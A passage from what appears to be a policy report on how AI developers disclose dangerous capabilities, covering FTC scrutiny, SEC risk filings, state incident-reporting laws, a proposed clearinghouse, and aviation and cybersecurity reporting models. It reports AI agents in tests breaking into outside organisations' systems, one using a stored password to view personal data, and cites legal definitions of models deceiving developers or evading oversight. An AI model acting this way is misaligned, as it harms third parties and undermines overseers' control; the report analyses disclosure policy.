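The FTC's interest in the evaluator METR may affect future disclosure more than its demands to the developers do. A developer can redact the public version of an evaluator's report, but it can't redact notes the FTC obtains from the evaluator. A cautious company lawyer might therefore advise against inviting an evaluator in, or want the evaluator to see less.

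Logs from the incidents have already influenced the argument about who is to blame. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told Reuters that reviews of the logs showed the agents following instructions rather than acting on their own. He has also suggested that developers who tell agents to hack in a test should be liable for the damage if the agents hack someone's real systems.

Such liability differs from liability for what a test finds. It makes testing more expensive, because the developer has to isolate its agents properly or pay for the damage. That is reasonable, because the owners of the hacked systems never agreed to take part. But the added expense can stop some tests. In the earlier example with a disclosure cost of 3, the developer tests when the test itself costs 1. If proper isolation raises the cost of the test to 2, the total cost of testing is 2.6, and not testing is cheaper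 again.

After its incidents, Anthropic suspended some cyber evaluations of unreleased models. It presented this as a safety measure, and there is no sign that it feared lawsuits. Even so, if the suspension were long, the company would learn less about its models before releasing them.

On 31 July a group of watchdog organisations and technology experts asked Congress to investigate the Hugging Face attack, and in September Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation of OpenAI. Eight states also sued OpenAI in October under consumer-protection law, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. That case concerns harm to young users of ChatGPT rather than cyberattacks.

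### Whether capability claims led to the export controls

The US Commerce Department imposed export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 within days of their release on 9 June, and Anthropic's customers lost access. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington to argue against the controls. The government lifted the controls around the end of the month.

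Anthropic had been describing models of this class as exceptionally capable of cyberattacks for the previous two months. If the government had restricted the models because of those statements, other developers would have a strong reason to publish less.

The evidence for this is weak. The reported trigger was an alleged jailbreak of Fable 5, although Anthropic's earlier warnings may have made officials take it more seriously. The Pentagon had also already fallen out with Anthropic over military use of Claude and, by mid-June, had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work to other companies' models.

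OpenAI's experience also counts against the idea. The company gave Astra its highest cyber rating in September and released the model two days later, apparently without similar controls. A developer might reasonably conclude that disclosing a capability is less risky than quarrelling with the government or having someone show that its safeguards fail.

### What companies tell their shareholders

Companies publicly traded in the United States must describe their important risks in filings to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) compared these filings with 1,901 incidents in which an AI system caused harm. For each incident, they checked whether the company had mentioned that type of risk beforehand and whether it did so in its next filing.

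| What the company disclosed | Share of incidents |
|---|---|
| The type of risk, both before and after the incident | 44.5% |
| The type of risk, only after the incident | 5.2% |
| The type of risk, only before the incident | 0.4% |
| Nothing about this type of risk | 50.0% |

Companies themselves reported only 33 of the incidents, or 1.7%. Investors learned less than the covered half suggests, because a general sentence about AI errors could count as a match. Meta, for example, added AI agents to its list of risks without acknowledging that the risk had already come true.

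Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies' filings were far more likely to cover harms that could cost the companies money. They mentioned the relevant risk for 67% of system failures, but for only 2% of harms to society as a whole, such as disinformation. Cyberattacks and weapons were among the best-covered risks, presumably because an attack can easily lead to lawsuits and lost customers.

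This supports the idea that liability makes companies pay attention to a danger, but it does not show that liability makes them test more, because a company can warn of cyberattacks in general without testing its own model.

The share of incidents involving a type of risk the company never mentioned fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research finding that share prices react less to an incident if the company had disclosed the risk. A broad warning is therefore useful to the company as well as easy to give, which may explain why such warnings have spread faster than reports of incidents.

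*Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) looks beyond SEC filings to the public documents of 200 of the world's largest companies. It estimates that 62% of the largest 1,000 acknowledge no AI risks. Weapons and cyberattacks were again among the risks mentioned most. But almost no company acknowledged "dangerous capabilities", which in this study means that an AI system itself acquires abilities such as hacking or deception. Companies seem more willing to mention criminal misuse of AI than the abilities an AI might have.

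Both studies cover only publicly traded companies, so they leave out OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic's IPO papers, which it filed publicly on 26 October, supply some of the missing information.

The risk disclosures in Anthropic's IPO filing are much more specific than those in a typical filing. They take up 93 of its 335 pages, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Anthropic reported that it had delayed training its next major model for more than a month to improve its protection against theft. It also described how four models had reached outside computer systems during tests, in sessions of 10 to 34 hours. One of the models found a stored password, took control of another organisation's system and viewed someone's personal data.

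Anthropic had announced three such break-ins in July and a fourth in September, so the filing probably added details rather than new incidents. A Reuters report, which NDTV carried as *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*, nevertheless called these failures "previously undisclosed". The filing did not name the organisations whose systems the models had entered.

Anthropic had strong legal reasons to be this open, given the strict rules for public offerings and the FTC's questions about the incidents. Its filing suggests that a developer will describe actual failures, not just hypothetical ones, when silence carries enough legal risk. This one case cannot show how developers behave without such scrutiny.

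Anthropic was less specific about capabilities. It acknowledged that people could misuse AI to carry out cyberattacks or design biological weapons, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that the company also told investors it could not guarantee it would correctly identify the capabilities it ought to restrict. That warning protects the company if a test misses something, but investors can't judge from it how good the tests are.

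Commentators disagreed about how frank Anthropic could safely be. The State of AI, a commentary site, argued that a candid description of the danger would give future plaintiffs an admission to use against the company, while a milder one would contradict what its own staff had said in public. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* on thezvi, thought Anthropic had chosen the milder version and played the danger down considerably.

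Investors do not seem to have been deterred. CBS News reported that they were expected to value Anthropic at more than $1 trillion, despite the FTC investigation and the admitted break-ins. For a company of that size, the delay to its next model may matter more than the legal costs, because competitors can use the time to catch up. A small developer with one product and little cash has much more to fear from a single lawsuit, so it has more reason not to run the test.

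## Confidential reporting systems and legal protection for those who report

Governments can require companies to report dangers, or they can make voluntary reporting less risky by protecting companies that do it. Three American states and the European Union have passed laws that require reports, but most of these duties begin only after someone has been harmed. A company that finds a dangerous capability in testing often has no duty to tell anyone until it releases the model.

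### What companies have to report

California, New York and Illinois require developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents". The terms in the table come from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen’s landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*. New York's law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

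| Law | What the company must report | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, Senate Bill 53 | A critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority such as the police in urgent cases |
| New York, RAISE Act | A critical safety incident | 72 hours, or 24 hours in urgent cases | A new office in the Department of Financial Services, or a suitable authority in urgent cases |
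| Illinois, Senate Bill 315 | A critical safety incident | 72 hours, or 24 hours in urgent cases | The state's emergency management agency and attorney general |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | A serious incident, such as a death or major damage to infrastructure | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
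| US securities rule | A cyber incident that matters to investors | Four business days after the company decides that it matters | The public, through a filing with the SEC |

*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) says that New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents differs markedly from California's law. The 72 hours begin as soon as the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred.

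California and New York exempt the reports from their public-records laws. In the EU, Article 78 of the AI Act requires officials to protect confidential information. The securities rule, by contrast, requires public disclosure because its purpose is to inform investors.

The maximum fines are much higher in the EU than in California or New York. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation. New York's limit is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to BillTrack50. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* reports that private citizens cannot sue under the New York law. The EU can fine a developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with annual revenue of $50 billion could face a fine of up to $1.5 billion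 in the EU for a failure that would cost it at most $1 million in California.

### Why a test result usually does not count

California's law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone accesses, changes or steals a model's weights (the files that contain the trained model), and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk leads to actual harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and someone dies or is injured.
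- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

New York uses the same definition, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* treats stolen weights the same way. Only deception by a model can count as a critical safety incident before anyone is harmed, and not if it happens in a test designed to provoke it. If a thief copies a model that can help people grow a dangerous virus, the developer has no critical safety incident to report until someone gets hurt.

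In the earlier example of the engineer, the company's unreleased model helped beginners through most of the steps of growing a virus. This result is not a critical safety incident, but the state could still learn of it in two ways.

California and New York require large developers to send regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their own internal use of a model, normally every three months. Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) describes a similar duty in Illinois. But a company could leave out a result about growing a virus by arguing that the danger comes from future customers, not its own staff. California also lets the developer choose another reasonable schedule, while New York's office has to agree to one.

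California and New York require developers to publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a model. The summary would cover danger from customers. But the developer can redact it and may publish it as late as the day of release, which leaves defenders no time to prepare.

The European code of practice is more likely to bring such a result to a government's attention. Developers that sign it agree to give the AI Office a detailed report on each of their most advanced models, including the results of capability evaluations, normally by the time they release the model in the EU. A company could still use a dangerous model internally for months before that report is due.

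The securities rule would not cover the engineer's finding, because nobody has broken into the company's systems. CNA concluded in September 2026 that a US company that discovers alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear duty to disclose it. The federal task force later told AI companies to report immediately, but it was again asking about safety incidents.

State officials who receive a warning have limited instructions for passing it on. California's law lets them send incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. New York's law lets its office send them to other government bodies. Neither law sets up a way to warn a private water company or another AI developer.

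### How a clearinghouse would handle a capability

O'Brien and colleagues designed their 2024 proposal for findings that have not yet caused harm. They call the clearinghouse a "coordinator". Suppose the university researcher who found that a model can break into water-pump controllers could use such a system:

1. **Report.** She fills in a standard form and sends it to the developer and the coordinator. The form identifies the model, explains the tests and their results, and marks how sensitive the information is. A company that reports would add its planned safeguards and the computing power it used for training. It would leave out the model's design, its training data and its training methods, which are trade secrets that a thief could use to build a similar model.
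2. **Triage.** The coordinator checks that this is a cyber capability and decides how urgent it is. Reports from developers and known experts could carry an electronic signature that moves them up the queue. Hers might wait longer.
3. **Distribution.** The coordinator sends the report to everyone in a working group on cyber threats, led by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Each kind of risk has its own group of agencies, companies and outside experts. The coordinator itself looks after risks that fit no agency, such as a model that can copy itself to other computers.
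4. **Response.** The working group repeats the test. If the finding holds up, the developer restricts access to the model, and the agencies help water companies protect their controllers. A threat to hundreds of lives would go to the President and the National Security Council.
5. **Publication.** The public learns of the capability after defenders have had time to act. O'Brien and colleagues want this period to be as long as possible, but they do not propose a standard disclosure window.

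For triage, they suggest adapting a method CISA uses for software flaws, which sorts them by the action they require, such as "track", "attend" or "act". They prefer this to the common practice of scoring flaws from 1 to 10, because an official can't tell what to do from a score based on technical severity. People would still have to agree on what the categories mean, since one expert might call a capability "high" risk if it could cause ten deaths, and another only if it could cause a thousand.

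The lack of a publication date is a more serious weakness. Agencies that want more time have little reason to finish, and the researcher cannot know when she will be allowed to publish, so she may decide not to use the system at all. A default date, with a procedure for extending it, would help keep her cooperation.

O'Brien and colleagues estimate that the coordinator would need 15 staff and about $8 million a year to handle 100 to 1,000 reports, or about seven to 67 per person. They expect most reports to come from five to ten companies that test their models roughly every quarter. The estimate holds only if the coordinator accepts reports of capabilities and not of individual software flaws, since Anthropic alone had reported more than 5,000 flaws to maintainers by November 2026.

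Some finders would need legal assurances before using the form. A researcher may commit an offence by receiving classified nuclear information that a model has worked out, or by making a drug when that is the only way to prove that a recipe works. Companies fear leaks and bad publicity. O'Brien and colleagues therefore want the coordinator to arrange legal protection before it asks for reports.

In their biological example, the response is much slower. Academic researchers test a tool that designs viruses and find that a growing share of its designs would probably work. A military laboratory confirms this. The agencies ask the developer to check who its users are, and work with DNA companies on screening that does not rely on a sequence resembling known pathogens. Meanwhile, many more people could have a similar tool within six to 12 months.

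In the real case of the disguised toxins, the researchers published their results and an improved screening tool two years after the first tests. At that speed, the defence in O'Brien and colleagues' example would arrive at least a year too late. Early reporting gives defenders more time, but it may not be enough.

The virus tool also improves a little with each version, so no single version may seem alarming enough to report. Several experts whom O'Brien and colleagues interviewed warned about this and said governments would eventually need continuous monitoring as well as reports of sudden jumps in capability.

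### What exists now

On 14 July 2026, the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that helps government agencies, infrastructure operators and AI companies find and fix software flaws that advanced AI models have discovered. Lau and colleagues report that the Treasury Department leads it, with help from CISA, the Department of Homeland Security and the Pentagon.

Gold Eagle could therefore handle the flaws in the water-pump controllers, but its announced task does not include assessing the model that found them. It also has no role in biology, so a virologist with a worrying result still has no obvious federal office to send it to.

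The federal framework for pre-release testing comes closer to covering capabilities. Under a June 2026 executive order, the government asks companies for access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. OpenAI submitted Astra, and its chief executive called the process "productive", according to CBS News. Thirty days would be enough to warn some infrastructure operators about a new cyber capability, but because the framework is confidential, outsiders cannot tell whether officials are supposed to warn them.

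A columnist at Semafor acknowledged that secret testing does not inspire confidence, and that governments do not approve medicines or test cars this way. But he thought there was little to hide yet, because no one knows how to certify an AI model as safe. In his view, the framework's real use is to give the government advance notice of cyber capabilities, which it would want to keep private anyway. That is a good reason to keep test results secret, but not to withhold the kinds of risk the government tests for or the names of the companies that took part, since neither would help an attacker.

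Developers can also warn each other. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, announced an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. It is unusual because it explicitly mentions capabilities. It does not cover non-members, and outsiders cannot see how often the companies use it. O'Brien and colleagues had found that companies were reluctant to share test results because they feared losing trade secrets and were unsure whether antitrust law allowed it.

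The UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), learn about capabilities mainly from their own tests of models. They depend on AI companies for access before release, and neither can order a power company to repair its systems.

O'Brien and colleagues thought the American institute, then called the US AI Safety Institute, could host the coordinator. Its parent agency sets technical standards and does not regulate anyone, so they expected companies to be less afraid of reporting to it. This argument is weaker now. The institute belongs to the Commerce Department, which imposed export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026, and the institute joined the talks about restoring access to them. Its director, Chris Fall, left in July after three months in the job. A company deciding whether to report a worrying test result might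 wonder who will read it and what else the department might do with it.

### How aviation protects people who report mistakes

On 1 December 1974 a TWA crew approaching Washington misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control, and their airliner hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood a similar instruction and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

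The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a reporting programme the following year. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 the space agency NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over the reports. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System still works in much the same way:

- A pilot, air traffic controller or mechanic describes a dangerous event or condition.
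- NASA analysts read the report and, if they see an urgent hazard, alert the FAA or others who can fix it.
- NASA removes the details that identify the reporter and returns a slip that proves when he filed the report.
- Researchers and the public can search the anonymous reports.

In exchange, the FAA will not fine a pilot or suspend his licence for a violation if he reported it within ten days, did not break the rules deliberately and has had no other violation in the past five years. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents. The FAA may still record the violation, and the programme does not protect him from his employer or from a lawsuit.

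NASA's aviation safety reporting system receives around 100,000 reports a year, which is good evidence that people trust it. The evidence that it prevents crashes is less direct. Flying has become much safer since the system began in 1976, but aircraft, training and air traffic control have also improved. People choose whether to report, so the number of reports doesn't show how often a problem occurs.

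AI developers could copy aviation's separation between the body that receives reports and the regulator, but they would find anonymity much harder. A near-miss report could come from any of several hundred thousand pilots, while only a few companies build the most advanced models, and perhaps a dozen people at one of them know about a given test. Removing an engineer's name from a report would not hide who she is. She would also need protection from dismissal, which the aviation system does not provide.

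The events reported also differ. Pilots mostly report something that has already gone wrong, often through an honest mistake, whereas a company that discovers a capability has usually done nothing wrong yet. Its next steps are what matter, so a promise to forgive past mistakes is of little use to it.

### The 2015 law on sharing cyber threats

O'Brien and colleagues suggest modelling a law for their coordinator on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. The act protects American companies that share "cyber threat indicators", such as the address of a server attackers are using or a description of how an attack works. A company must first remove personal information unrelated to the threat.

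If the company follows the rules, nobody can successfully sue it for sharing the information. Competitors can exchange indicators without breaking antitrust law. The government does not release what it receives in response to public-records requests, and regulators may not use it to punish the company for lawful activities. The company also keeps its trade-secret protection for what it shares.

The act mainly disadvantages people whose data the company might reveal by sharing too much, because they can no longer sue over it. Victims of a cyberattack lose less, because the act protects the company only for sharing information, and they can still sue it for leaving its systems unprotected.

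The evidence on whether legal protection persuades companies to share information is mixed. Many businesses and security groups value the protection and have lobbied to keep it. But in 2024 the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reported that the number of indicators shared through the government's automated system fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022, even though the protection was in force throughout. The inspector general attributed the fall partly to the loss of one important contributor. Companies also need to get useful information back and to trust the system that holds theirs.

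Congress let the act expire on 30 September 2025, revived it in November, and later extended it to 30 September 2026. A company that wants to rely on the act therefore has to check whether it is still in force. This uncertainty would be a serious problem for capability reports, because a lawyer who is unsure whether a report is protected will probably advise the company to wait.

Even when in force, the act fits dangerous capabilities poorly. A description of how a model exploited a particular controller might count as a threat indicator because it describes an attack method, but a statement that the model scored far above human experts in a hacking test probably would not. A finding about growing biological viruses has nothing to do with cybersecurity. To cover such findings, Congress would have to write a new, precise definition.

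### Bills that offer protection in return for disclosure

A law can protect a company's report, or it can protect the company from claims over harm its product causes. In the earlier example, a criminal uses a model to shut down a hospital. Suppose the developer had already reported to a clearinghouse that the model could do this.

If the law protects only the report, the hospital cannot use the report in court but can still demand the original test results and question the engineers, so its claim is almost as strong as before. If the law gives the developer immunity for the harm, the hospital may get no compensation.

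A law that protects only the report is much fairer to victims but gives the company less. It removes the additional legal risk of telling the government, but the test results still exist, so a company that would rather not create them has the same reason as before not to test. Such a law therefore works best alongside a duty to run certain tests.

The RISE Act, which Republican senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would make developers immune from some lawsuits over mistakes that AI systems make when doctors, lawyers and other professionals use them. In return, developers would have to publish information about each model's abilities, limits and instructions, and update it within 30 days of discovering an important new way the model can fail. Reckless developers would lose the immunity. The bill would do little for dangerous capabilities, because the immunity would apply only when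 a professional uses AI to serve a client, which excludes crimes such as an attack on a hospital.

In its original form, California's Senate Bill 813 would have offered a broader defence against claims for injury and property damage. To get it, a developer would have needed a safety certificate for its model from a private organisation approved by the state. This would have rewarded the developer for passing an audit rather than for reporting bad news. A developer that told the certifier about a dangerous capability might have lost the certificate and with it the defence.

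The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would give companies a single set of national rules. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), developers of the most advanced models would have to publish information about them, plan for severe risks, report safety incidents and accept review by independent organisations. The office of Democrat Lori Trahan, one of its two authors, said the bill would bring the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control.

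Companies can reasonably object to sending different reports to several states on different deadlines. Congress could create a single reporting system without cancelling the state laws, because California and New York already let their officials recognise a federal reporting rule that is at least as strict as their own. A developer that follows the recognised rule then does not have to report separately to the state.

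Trahan seems to be moving in that direction. By the end of November she was rewriting the bill to override only weaker state laws and require more incident reports, according to Lau and colleagues. The new version would also add disclosure and audit rules for AI systems that help build their successors. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes. If the bill does not pass by January, its supporters will have to reintroduce it in a Congress where Democrats control both chambers.

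Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act, also from July 2026, would create a framework for testing models before release and a voluntary system for reporting safety incidents. The testing could reveal a capability early. The reporting system would have the same problem as the state laws if it accepted only incidents. Because reporting would be voluntary, the system might also receive few reports without strong protection for those who make them.

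Another federal bill would require companies to report dangerous behaviour by their models, such as attempts to evade human oversight, even if no one has been harmed. Its sponsor called it a "catch-it-early and sound-the-alarm bill", according to CNA. However, a model that answers a terrorist's questions about viruses would not be evading oversight.

The House version of the annual defence bill would create a Pentagon-wide programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, with protection for whistleblowers. The bill has a better chance of becoming law than most standalone bills. The programme could test how such reporting works in practice, though mainly for systems the military uses.

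### When protection should end

O'Brien and colleagues want companies to be able to share their results without risking regulatory liability, leaked trade secrets or damage to their reputation. The protection from regulatory liability could go too far. For example, a company might report that its model can help beginners make a weapon, release the model the next week without new safeguards, and then tell the regulator that the report protects it.

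Aviation rules excuse honest mistakes but not deliberate violations, and a law on AI capabilities could follow a similar principle. It could stop regulators and plaintiffs from using a company's report against it, but the company would still be responsible for what it did after finding the danger. The company would lose this protection if it left out results it knew were important, because otherwise it could report a mild version of the finding and withhold the worst part.

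With these limits, the law would give victims a better chance than they have when a company never reports. Officials might prevent the attack, and if they failed, the hospital could still show that the developer knew of the danger and did too little. The limits would also make the offer less attractive to companies, so a purely voluntary system would probably miss the companies with the most to hide.

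### Who checks a secret system

If reports are secret, the public cannot see whether a company reported honestly or whether officials responded. An agency might ignore a warning because acting on it would delay a model that the government wants to use.

California's law requires an annual public summary of critical safety incidents from 2027, and New York's from 2028. Both states must remove names and combine the information. With so few large developers, officials will have trouble writing a useful summary that does not reveal which company it describes, and they may publish little more than the number of incidents.

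A clearinghouse could still publish facts about its work, such as how many reports it received, how long it took to answer them and how often it warned organisations outside government. An inspector with access to the files could check whether officials had ignored a serious report. The clearinghouse could release a report, with any hazardous details removed, once the danger has passed or become widely known. None of this would help an attacker much, and a finder who could see that the system worked would have less reason to go public.

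### What a clearinghouse should store

A central collection of reports about what AI models can do would be valuable to spies and criminals. In January 2024 hackers broke into a CISA system that contained security plans for American chemical plants. CISA found no evidence that they had copied the data, but it had to warn the plants that the hackers might have. CISA is one of the agencies that O'Brien and colleagues suggest as a home for the coordinator.

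They would limit the damage by collecting only what the coordinator needs for triage and restricting who may see it. Under California's law, companies' internal-use reports are likewise open only to staff with a specific need to know. The most important step is keeping the method separate from the rest of the finding. To warn the water companies, the coordinator needs to know that the model can take over their controllers and how strong the evidence is, but not which inputs make the model do it. The developer and the laboratory that repeats the test can keep those inputs, so that a thief who broke into the clearinghouse would learn of the danger but not get a working attack.

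This separation is harder to maintain when the developer itself is under suspicion. If an outside researcher believes a company is ignoring her, she must give the full evidence to someone else, or officials cannot check her claim. For biology, the recipient could be a government laboratory that already handles dangerous pathogens and the information about them.
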